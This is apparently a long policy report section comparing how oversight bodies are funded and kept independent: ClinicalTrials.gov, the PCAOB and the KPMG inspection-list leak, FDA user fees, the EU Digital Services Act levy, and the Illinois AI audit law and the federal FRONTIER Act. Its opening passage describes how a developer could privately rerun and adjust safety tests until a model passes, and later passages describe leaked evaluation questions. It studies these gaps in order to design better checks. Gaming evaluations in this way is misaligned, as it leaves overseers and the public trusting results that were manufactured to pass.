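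AI developers could evade registration more easily than drug companies can. A drug company can't secretly run a large trial several times and register only the last attempt, because each one needs patients, doctors and ethical approval. An AI developer could run a safety test privately overnight, adjust the model or the test until the model passed, and then register the next run as its first. A registry of AI evaluations would catch this only if it also had the developer's internal test logs, or if an outside evaluator wrote new questions after the developer had registered the model.

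### Dependence on one government

ClinicalTrials.gov is government-funded, so it does not have to please sponsors, but it depends on Congress passing a budget. When Congress failed to pass one in autumn 2025, parts of the US government shut down. By mid-October the registry was accepting new entries only for trials covered by the 2007 law, according to Loma Linda University's (2025) guidance to its researchers. Citeline's *Clinical trial registration and the US government shutdown* describes registration continuing for a broader group, including trials that the US government funded or that took place in a US state. Sponsors of other trials reported delays.

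The effects reached Canada, where research rules require registration before the first participant joins a trial and many researchers use the American registry. University of Calgary's *ClinicalTrials.gov Registration Temporarily Unavailable* (2025) reported that researchers could not register new trials there. This conflicts with Citeline's account, perhaps because the university was describing its own researchers' experience. Researchers could use other registries, but Citeline warned that some were receiving more submissions and might not keep up.

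ClinicalTrials.gov was working normally again by early December (UBC's *Clinical Trial Registration Following Resumption of U.S. Government Services* (2025)). The journals' rules limited the damage because they count the date a researcher first submits an entry as the registration date, even if the entry becomes public later. An AI custodian should likewise automatically give developers a timestamped receipt for each deposit, so that an interruption in service doesn't make a deposit look late or excuse a developer who missed the deadline.

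An earlier shutdown had also disrupted the registry. Patients could not join some new trials because nobody could register the trials, according to Pharma IQ's *Clinicaltrials.gov Shutdown Reveals Importance of IT to Modern Medicine*. After press coverage and an inquiry from a member of Congress, the health department found money to keep the site running with minimal staff. Officials could therefore protect the registry when they chose to, but researchers could not count on this.

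A government can also weaken a registry without closing it. *A year after sounding the alarm* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has cut staff and grants at NIH, and that employees expect further overhauls. NIH's total budget looks little changed, but experts say the disruption is deeper than the total suggests (Kim, 2026, *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show*). It is unclear whether the cuts have affected ClinicalTrials.gov. Slower checks on incoming results would be much harder for outsiders to notice than a shutdown.

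By August 2025, German health researchers were preparing for possible disruption to ClinicalTrials.gov, according to *German Health Researchers Prep for Possible Disruptions to PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov* (Orr and Bruce, 2025). Researchers in Canada have suggested setting up a national registry in case they lose access to the American one. More registries would reduce dependence on one government, but each would need its own funding, and a sponsor could more easily hide a trial if the registries didn't share their records. The WHO network reduces this problem by collecting entries in one searchable portal, to which ISRCTN sends its data every week. Regularly copying AI records to custodians in other countries would give similar protection, though developers and governments would resist sending confidential files abroad. Sharing only an index and hashes would be easier, but the files couldn't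 be restored from these if the original custodian lost them.

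## Levies on the watched industry: audit oversight, drug review and online platforms

Taxpayers fund ClinicalTrials.gov, but a levy makes an industry pay for its own watcher. The law sets a levy by formula, and every company the formula covers has to pay it. Unlike with a fee for service, such as an ordinary audit fee, a company can't withhold the money after a bad finding or take it to a more lenient watcher.

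A levy brings r (the chance of losing the client, in the condition for honest reporting) close to zero for any single company. But companies can still lobby politicians together to cut the levy, attach conditions to it or abolish the body that spends it. Some proposals for overseeing AI would rely on a levy, so it matters how often industries lobby in this way and what they achieve.

### Audit oversight after Enron

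Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts in partnerships, including some that its finance chief ran. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for other work. As the SEC began asking questions, Andersen staff shredded large numbers of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it lost nearly all its clients. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

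American accountants had largely policed themselves until then. The big firms reviewed one another's work, and about a month after Enron's bankruptcy Deloitte gave Andersen's quality controls a favourable report. The accountants' professional body funded the Public Oversight Board, which supervised these reviews, but no law required it to keep doing so. In 2000 the SEC wanted the board to check whether firms were obeying the rules on independence, and the profession refused to pay for the work.

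Congress replaced this system in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects audits and punishes misconduct. It also required the board to make firms keep their audit papers for at least seven years.

The PCAOB gets most of its income from an annual "accounting support fee". The board adopts a budget, which the SEC must approve, and the fee can't exceed the expenses in that budget that the law lets the PCAOB recover, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026). For 2026 the fee is $306 million. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026) gives the split as $280.3 million from companies with publicly traded securities and $25.7 million from brokers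 and dealers. The companies divide their part by size:

company's fee = $280.3 million × (its market value ÷ the total market value of all paying companies)

A company that made up 1% of the total would owe $2.8 million, regardless of what the inspectors thought of its auditor. Companies worth less than $75 million are exempt, and investment funds count at a tenth of their value. Companies can hardly refuse to pay, because an auditor may not sign a clean opinion for a company whose fee is overdue.

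The PCAOB oversees auditors but gets most of its money from a levy on their clients. Audit firms pay only registration and annual fees. The levy ultimately falls on the clients' shareholders, so it comes close to charging the people who rely on the audits. Because it is compulsory, it also avoids the free riding that undermined subscriptions to credit ratings.

PCAOB inspectors publish unwelcome findings. They concluded that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some working in countries that admitted PCAOB inspectors and others in countries that kept them out. Auditors open to inspection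 were more likely to warn that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The two groups of countries may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a levy-funded inspector can improve the work of auditors whom clients still choose and pay.

Investors see only part of what the inspectors find. In its published reports, the PCAOB doesn't name the companies whose audits were deficient, and it must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

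### KPMG and the inspection list

KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, had been doing worse than its rivals in PCAOB inspections. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB official who brought confidential information with him, including a list of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine. Two of his former PCAOB colleagues, one about to join KPMG and the other hoping to, later gave the firm more lists. KPMG staff reviewed the files for those audits before the inspectors arrived.

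The scheme ended in early 2017, when a KPMG partner who had received advance notice of an inspection reported the leak and the firm told the regulators. Prosecutors charged six people in 2018. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over the leak and staff cheating on training tests.

KPMG could not cut the PCAOB's budget, but it could offer the inspectors careers, and a levy does not remove that temptation. The leak also defeated the purpose of inspecting a sample, because a firm that knows the sample only has to tidy up those files. The colleges that did the back-checks in Gujarat avoided this problem by arriving unannounced.

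An AI developer would gain as much from seeing an evaluator's unpublished test questions as an audit firm does from learning which audits will be inspected, and it can pay staff far more than the evaluator does. Choosing the inspection sample shortly before an inspection and showing it to very few people would make leaks less likely. Requiring inspectors to wait before joining a firm they had inspected would make its job offers less attractive. If a custodian had held copies of KPMG's audit files from the day each audit ended, inspectors could also have seen what the firm added later.

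### Political control of the PCAOB

No individual payer can threaten the PCAOB, but the SEC controls its budget and leadership. Congress let the SEC remove board members only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, and the SEC can now dismiss them at will. The SEC removed the PCAOB's chairman in 2021, under a Democratic president. In July 2025, under a Republican president, PCAOB chair Erica Williams resigned at the request of SEC chairman Paul Atkins.

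In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work into the SEC. Supporters argued that the two bodies duplicated each other's work. Opponents feared losing experienced inspectors and the PCAOB's agreements with foreign governments, including one with China that had taken years to obtain. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled in June that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, and the final law omitted it.

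The PCAOB survived, but its budget has shrunk. In January 2026 the SEC approved a budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and cut the support fee by 18.4%. It also cut the chair's pay by 52% and other board members' pay by 42%, according to CFO Dive. The PCAOB has adopted a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs SEC approval (Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That would be about an eighth less than the 2025 budget.

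General rules on government spending apply to this money even though it doesn't come from taxes. According to the SEC's order, automatic federal spending limits hold back 5.7% of the 2026 budget, or $20.6 million, until the following year. The government shutdown in autumn 2025 also delayed the SEC's comments on the budget.

In a statement quoted in King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026), Atkins defended tight control, arguing that the support fee works as a tax on public companies and that budget oversight checks the board's considerable power over audit firms. His argument is reasonable, since a body that could set its own levy without outside approval would have little reason to control its costs. But according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget*, PCAOB board member Kara Stein said that the power to match private-sector pay had been essential for regulating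 such a complex profession.

The PCAOB's priorities have changed too. In June 2026 it proposed scrapping some of its 2024 quality control rules, including one that made the largest auditors use an outside expert to evaluate their quality control systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Its new five-year strategy directs enforcement towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. That is a defensible use of limited money, but an AI overseer with the same policy would act only after harm had occurred.

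Not all of this can be called capture by auditors, because elected governments are entitled to change regulatory policy and audit firms don't always want less regulation. For example, the SEC also plans to ease some post-Enron audit rules, and accounting firms are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees that they could lose as a result (Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*). There is also no evidence yet on whether audits have become worse. But the SEC was still able to cut the levy by almost a fifth in a single year, even though no company could withhold it.

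### Drug-review fees

American drug companies have helped pay for the FDA's review of their products since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992. In the 2025 financial year, an application that required clinical data cost $4.3 million, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*, and companies paid an annual program fee of just over $400,000 for each approved product.

A company pays the application fee whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug, and unlike the buyer of an ordinary service, it has no other agency to turn to. The statutory fee formula also keeps the agency from earning more by approving more drugs. It sets a total for the year, adjusted for inflation and workload. Application fees have to supply 20% of that total and program fees 80%, according to the Federal Register notice for 2026. If the FDA approves more drugs, more products share the same 80%,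 and the fee for each one falls.

The FDA collected $1.458 billion in these fees in 2025 (FDA). One application fee was about 0.3% of that, too little to give the agency a financial reason to relax its standards for any single application.

In return for industry fees, the FDA promised to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months, and on priority drugs within six. It can meet a deadline by rejecting a drug, so these targets encourage quick decisions but not necessarily approvals.

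Reviews became faster. *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) puts the average review in 1992 at more than 29 months and the median approval time today at 12 months for standard applications and eight for priority ones. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, attributes all of the improvement to PDUFA. Other things changed over those three decades, but the fees help to pay for a drug-review programme with the equivalent of more than 5,000 full-time staff, so they very likely made some difference.

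### Approvals just before the deadline

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, asked whether the deadlines had led the FDA to approve drugs too hastily. They examined the timing of decisions on new drugs submitted from 1950 to 2005 and found that approvals clustered in the weeks before the deadline once PDUFA began. Among drugs submitted since January 1993, they then compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others.

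The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Both estimates were very imprecise. For withdrawals, the data were compatible with odds anywhere from 1.3 to 28 times as high.

FDA staff found errors in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, but said that many more were missing from the FDA's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures.

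| | Drugs | Later withdrawal or black-box warning, first version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved just before a deadline | 88 | 14% | 15% |
| Approved at other times | 226 | 3% | 5% |

The gap remained, but the corrected percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so reclassifying a few drugs could change the result considerably.

In a second study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) covered a longer period and more kinds of safety problem, and again found more problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. Their explanation is that everyone can see a missed deadline and Congress can quickly punish it by cutting resources, whereas the harm from a hasty approval is uncertain and may take years to appear. They suspect that the final stage of a review suffers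 most, when officials settle the label warnings and the risk-management plan.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this study also contained errors and ignored obvious differences between the drugs. After cleaning the data and adding controls, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an FDA economist defending his agency's record, but the objection is reasonable because reviewers may approve straightforward drugs early and need all the available time for difficult ones, which would then have more safety problems under any timetable.

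The fees can't be the only source of rushed approvals, because regulators also review less carefully to finish pending work when they have no agreement with industry. Cohen, Gurun and Li, in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges later had more serious side effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. Difficult drugs are probably no more likely than easy ones to be ready just before a holiday, so this is better evidence that hurrying does harm.

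*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) also estimated a benefit from speed: quicker access to drugs under PDUFA had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even if the act were blamed for every drug that the FDA later withdrew, the loss would be no more than about 56,000 years. The deadlines may therefore have been worthwhile even if they had the side effects that Carpenter and colleagues describe.

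An AI verifier has less reason to hurry than a drug reviewer, because patients may die waiting for a drug, whereas a month's delay to a new model would harm few people. A law that funded AI verifiers through a levy could reasonably set them a deadline, but should let them extend it when they find something alarming.

### Renegotiating the fees every five years

Unlike the support fee that funds the PCAOB, PDUFA expires every five years. If Congress doesn't renew it by 30 September 2027, the FDA will lose its authority to collect the fees. Before each renewal, FDA officials negotiate a "commitment letter" with the drug industry that sets out what the agency will do over the next five years, including its deadlines.

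The current round of negotiations began in 2025 and took more than a year, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. FDA minutes show that industry negotiators proposed a change to one part of the draft letter, the FDA accepted it, and both sides then declared the wording settled. The industry also suggested changes to the goals of the outside assessments written into the letter, so companies that the FDA reviews helped decide how outsiders would judge the agency's work.

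Patient and consumer groups had a smaller role. Officials met them several times during the talks, and in April 2026 gave them an overview of an already drafted agreement. The groups raised concerns about public health, transparency and independent researchers' access to data (FDA). At a half-hour meeting in May, officials told them that the negotiations with industry were over (FDA). The public could comment on the proposed letter until October, and the FDA must send the final version to Congress by 15 January 2027.

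The resulting terms are mostly sensible. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes new meetings to resolve problems at drug factories, and a single three-month deadline extension that the FDA could use after finding such problems. An outside assessor would study how to reduce "avoidable" rejections, missed deadlines and extensions. Helping companies fix a factory before the FDA's decision also benefits patients. But an agency with a standing commitment to avoid rejections may come to see every rejection as a failure.

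Congress would have to approve separate changes to the fees. A company that had run at least one early trial in the United States would pay half the application fee, and only American companies would qualify for the small-business waiver. Neither change would improve reviews. Once politicians can reopen a fee formula, they can use it for other purposes, in this case to attract research to the country.

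The drug industry can't credibly threaten to end the fees, because it needs the FDA to have enough reviewers. The Chamber of Commerce wants Congress to renew PDUFA "without delay". Instead of opposing the fees, companies bargain over the conditions attached to them. In February 2026 their negotiators asked why spending on staff had risen in a year when the FDA cut jobs (Eglovitch (2026), in *PDUFA VIII*). Anyone paying the fees might ask that, but patients, who bear the risk of a bad drug, weren't there to ask their own questions.

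A five-year renewal would be riskier in AI, where a handful of frontier developers could easily agree on their demands. A permanent levy would give them fewer opportunities to press those demands. If the terms did need regular review, insurers, customers and public-interest groups could negotiate alongside the companies.

### The Digital Services Act: a levy on platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 applies both a levy and "auditee pays" to the same companies. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content. The European Commission supervises them and charges them an annual fee to cover its estimated costs. Each service must also hire an outside firm to audit it at least once a year.

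The Commission divides its costs in proportion to each service's monthly users in the EU. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year, so a company that made a loss that year pays nothing. The Commission shares out any shortfall among companies still below their caps. In the invented example below, supervision costs €24 million.

| | EU users | Share by users | Net income | Cap | Final fee |
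|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A | 150 million | €12 million | €50 billion | €25 million | €22 million |
| Platform B | 100 million | €8 million | €4 billion | €2 million | €2 million |
| Platform C | 50 million | €4 million | Loss | €0 | €0 |

Platform A has half the users but pays 92% of the cost. The profit-based cap protects companies that can't afford the fee, but it also makes the Commission depend on a few very profitable ones. This kind of cap would be a particularly poor choice for AI, because a developer can lose billions while training some of the most dangerous models. Computing power or spending would be a better basis.

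Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023. Meta objected that loss-making companies paid nothing however much supervision they needed, and TikTok disputed the Commission's estimate of its users. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled both fee decisions on the narrower ground that the Commission had set its method for counting users in decisions on individual companies. The court held that the method was an essential part of the fee formula, so the Commission should have set it in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and national governments can block.

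The companies saved little by winning. The court kept the fees in force for up to 12 months so that the Commission could adopt the method properly, and it did not exempt the companies from paying for their supervision. The case still shows that a levy is vulnerable to legal challenge wherever officials have discretion over the formula. An AI levy based on computing power would need a legal definition of how to measure that power before the first bill went out.

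### Audits that the platforms buy

The Digital Services Act has stronger independence rules than most "auditee pays" systems. An auditor can't sell the platform related services in the 12 months before or after the audit. The fee can't depend on the result, and no firm can audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments or negative. The platform must publish the report and explain how it will respond to any criticism. It may remove confidential information from the public version, but the Commission gets the full text.

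These rules limit side business and long relationships, but they do little to change r. The platform still picks the auditor and can pick another the next year. Ten years is also twice the fixed term that Moore and colleagues suggested for accountants.

The first reports came out in late 2024, many of them from the large accounting firms. Auditors recorded failures at several platforms. But the act uses broad terms such as "systemic risk", and auditors often tested a platform against its own benchmarks. Some also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so their reports gave no opinion on some of the most contested questions.

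The accuracy of the audits is hard to judge because the act doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of the auditors' tests, and outsiders lack the internal data to do so. The Commission's own investigations are the closest thing to a repeat check. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, gaps in its advertising archive and barriers to researchers. Comparing such decisions with the auditors' conclusions about the same duties would be a good test, but the Commission investigates only a few platforms, those where it already suspects a problem.

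## AI audit laws and bills: who hires, pays and keeps the evidence

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the first state law that requires AI developers to undergo outside audits. The developers hire their own auditors, as companies do under the EU's Digital Services Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that California and New York had already imposed transparency, safety and reporting duties on large developers. According to DLA Piper (2026), the three laws are very similar apart from the audit.

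The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The audit duty covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

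### Hiring and paying the Illinois auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The developer picks the auditor and may pay it, but neither the payment nor its amount can depend on the result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety, but it doesn't need a licence.

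The ban on result-based pay stops a developer from tying the auditor's fee to a favorable finding, but it doesn't change r, the chance of losing the client after an adverse finding. The developer can still pay this year's fee in full and hire a more agreeable auditor next year. The act has no fixed term for auditors, no protection against dismissal and no limit on how many years they can stay. The Digital Services Act does limit auditors' other business with the companies they audit and the length of those relationships.

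Illinois developers also have a direct reason to want an audit that finds no violations. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own published safety framework, and the developer must send the attorney general a redacted copy of the audit. An auditor who records a violation may therefore give the state evidence to fine the auditor's own client. A $1 million fine is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year, but bad publicity could cost it much more.

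The act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares would presumably count, and the audit fee can't, since the act permits it. Commercial partnerships are harder to classify. Accenture is both Anthropic's evaluator and its commercial partner. It could audit Anthropic under this law if "financial interest" means only ownership, but probably couldn't if the term includes a large stake in the other company's commercial success. The attorney general or a court will have to decide.

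The act allows a developer to pay the auditor but doesn't require it, so a donor-funded group could do the audit for free. That would remove the fee as a source of pressure, but the auditor would still depend on the developer for access, because the developer could choose a different auditor the following year.

The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has published and followed a framework covering ten topics, including how it tests for dangerous abilities, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of using them internally. The developer writes this framework, and a vague one is easier to comply with. The first audits under the Digital Services Act had the same problem.

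The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state Senate passed, funds the state's own oversight with a levy on large developers. Each pays its "pro rata share" of the cost of running the law, plus any shortfall from earlier years. The Act doesn't specify whether developers should share the cost equally or in proportion to revenue, computing power or something else. The EU lost a court case over how it had set a similar formula, so Illinois would be wise to settle its own formula before it sends the first invoices.

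### Where the Illinois evidence stays

The developer has to show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of documents it has published with redactions. But it can make the auditor read this material on the developer's premises, and can restrict the auditor from taking notes or from copying, keeping or removing documents.

These restrictions serve a serious purpose, because a developer's safety tests can contain instructions that would help somebody build a weapon. But an auditor who leaves with only a final report can't later prove that the evidence supported it. Unlike American rules for accountants, the act doesn't require auditors to keep working papers.

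The developer gets the report and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the same redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management agency, which administers the law. These officials can ask for access to the report, but again "with redactions". The developer must describe and justify its redactions and keep the removed material for five years. The act doesn't require any official to check the justification. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment suggest that the lack of a check could matter a good deal.

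The drafters seem to have expected the state to hold more, because another clause exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests if the state obtains them. However, no clause requires anyone to hand them over. The attorney general could presumably demand them in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue, and those grounds might be in the same documents.

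The developer must keep the full report for as long as "a frontier model is deployed", plus five years. Read literally, this rule would require a company that always has some frontier model deployed to keep every audit report indefinitely. The rule doesn't cover the logs, test results and messages behind the report.

On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, an audit's grade cannot be higher than the grade of its evidence. Having Illinois appoint and pay the auditor would therefore not raise the grade of an audit that relies on logs the developer could rewrite.

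Developers' employees could fill some of the gaps, but the law may not protect them if they speak to the auditor. The version passed by the Illinois Senate protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list outside auditors. The dismissals at OpenAI give employees good reason to notice this omission.

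### The federal bill

In June 2026 US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It also covered workforce training, AI literacy and international standards, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

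On 23 July they and four colleagues from both parties introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as part of the same broader project. Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, had worried about the June draft, but in a statement carried by Capitol Releases called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. Purser praised its auditing rules and its narrower limits on state law but still wanted some improvements. AVERI exists to promote audits, so it could be expected to support a bill that requires them.

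The new bill's limits on state law are narrower but would last longer. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas (disclosing catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting), and it drops the three-year expiry date. It would probably displace the Illinois audit, although lawyers could argue about whether an existing duty is "new". Illinois law lets a developer comply by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if the federal law requires outside audits.

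Congress has moved slowly. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of early September. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI has endorsed the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

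The FRONTIER Act sets two levels of outside checking, based on a developer's revenue and spending on AI development over the previous three years. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, needs a yearly compliance audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, also needs continuous assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO).

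A developer is covered only if it meets both tests. A company that spent $20 billion on training models and sold nothing would therefore need neither an audit nor an IVO, though it might be building the most dangerous system. The Illinois revenue test would exclude it too. The federal regulator could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power and money but couldn't lower them. That is a strange choice, because the bill requires the regulator to consider improvements in efficiency, which let developers train equally capable models with less computing power.

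The compliance audit copies the Illinois rules on hiring, payment and financial interests almost word for word, including the developer's power to restrict copying. It adds a requirement that the developer give the auditor timely access to staff and systems. What the government would see is less clear, because one clause gives officials a redacted report, while another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the full version to the Commerce Department. The second clause is the better rule, and the sponsors should remove the conflict before a developer exploits it.

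### Licensing the verifiers

The IVO idea reached lawmakers before the FRONTIER Act. In 2025 Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, backed California's SB 813. Under the bill, the state attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had a legal defence in injury lawsuits. As with an investment-grade credit rating, the developer would have been buying something valuable from the body that assessed it. The bill failed, but Connecticut has since set up a voluntary pilot programme.

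The FRONTIER Act makes the assessment compulsory for very large developers and gives them no such legal defence. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. An applicant would have to submit a plan describing its tests, its methods for judging a developer's safeguards, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. It would also have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. The regulations would have to require IVOs to report their sources of funding and revenue and to check their leaders and staff for conflicts of interest.

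An IVO would report at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven days to give its opinion of the response. If the IVO later learned that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have to file a new report within a week. The IVO would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the developer to suspend the model.

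This table compares the terms in the Illinois act with those in the federal bill.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the watcher | Developer | Developer | Developer, from IVOs that the government has licensed |
| Who pays | Developer may pay | Developer may pay | No clause, but presumably the developer |
| Conflicts barred | A financial interest in each other; pay that depends on the result | Same as Illinois | Left mostly to regulations; IVO must show independence from the AI industry |
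| Who receives the report first | Developer | Developer | Developer and Under Secretary at the same time |
| Who keeps the evidence | Developer keeps the full report while a frontier model is deployed, plus five years | Same as Illinois | Developer and IVO each keep the full report and supporting material for at least five years |
| Which officials may see it unredacted | No clause gives officials this right | Unclear, because two clauses conflict | Under Secretary and US Attorney General, on request |

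The bill bars result-based pay for the compliance auditor but not for the IVO, which is odd because the IVO is the more important of the two checks. The Under Secretary could extend the ban to the IVO through the conflict-of-interest regulations, and probably would.

The IVO duty might also start late or not at all. Developers would have a year to comply after the government licensed the first IVO able to take on a client. Few specialists are free of ties to developers, so if the government interpreted independence strictly, it might find no suitable applicants. Even the largest developers would then undergo only the compliance audit.

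### Two copies of the IVO's evidence

IVOs would be custodians as well as verifiers, because they would have to keep the material behind each report. A developer could set only "narrowly tailored" security rules, and it could hardly forbid all copying, because the IVO would then break its duty to keep records. The IVO would have to describe in its report any important limit on its access. If the developer lost or altered a file, investigators could check the IVO's copy.

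The FRONTIER Act would also make it harder to soften a finding once the report is finished. The government would receive the report at the same time as the developer, so neither could quietly replace it. But the bill doesn't stop an IVO from showing the developer a draft first. This can help correct honest mistakes, but it also lets the developer ask for gentler wording. The duty to keep "supporting" material should cover these drafts and any messages about them, and the regulations should say so explicitly.

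The five-year minimum may be too short. In the Tesla case, an IVO that kept its copy only that long could have destroyed it before the missing data surfaced. The bill also has no plan for an IVO's archive if the IVO goes bankrupt or loses its licence, so its records, unlike a notary's deeds, could disappear.

Enforcement of the record-keeping rules also looks weak. Developers could face fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking most of the IVO rules, but the list of fines leaves out the duties to keep records and show them to officials. It does include the subsection that lets state attorneys general sign up for reports, which a developer cannot violate. The drafters may have cited the wrong subsection letter. As written, a developer that deleted its assessment records would face no fine under this part of the bill, though other laws on destroying evidence might apply.

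Outsiders would have to rely on the redacted version, because the bill exempts IVO reports and supporting material from federal freedom-of-information requests. The bill would give officials a way to challenge excessive redactions, which Illinois does not. If the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general objected, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to examine the full report and decide whether the developer had redacted too much.

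### Developers hiring their own referees

The Institute for Law and AI, a legal think tank, criticised this kind of arrangement in 2026 for letting developers hire the IVOs that assess them. Fathom and the bill's sponsors reply that competition, licensing and the threat of losing their licences would discipline the IVOs.

The criticism applies fully to Illinois. The state doesn't license auditors, penalize dishonest ones or arrange for anyone to repeat their work. An auditor who hid a violation might still face a lawsuit or lose its reputation, but those risks existed before the act.

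The federal bill's licensing test would keep out a firm with no relevant skill or an obvious stake in a developer. But it also requires an applicant to be independent of the AI industry as a whole, and a licensed IVO's main clients would be the biggest companies in that industry. Counting their fees against independence would disqualify any IVO that did no other work, while ignoring the fees would leave out the most obvious conflict of interest. The Under Secretary could instead limit how much of an IVO's income came from one client, but, as Brundage and colleagues warned, a strict limit would be hard to meet.

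The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence after finding that models it had verified didn't reach an acceptable level of risk mitigation. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer's failure to act was to blame. This exception is useful because it would protect IVOs that report bad news. However, a cautious IVO might list every conceivable weakness and leave officials to guess which ones were serious.

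The threat of revocation deters an IVO more when it has more clients. Suppose, as in the first example of honest reporting, that each client is worth $10 million and an honest adverse report costs the IVO $5 million on average. If revocation would cost the IVO all its clients, the chance that a cover-up leads to revocation must be at least 50% to deter an IVO with one client, 25% with two and 12.5% with four.

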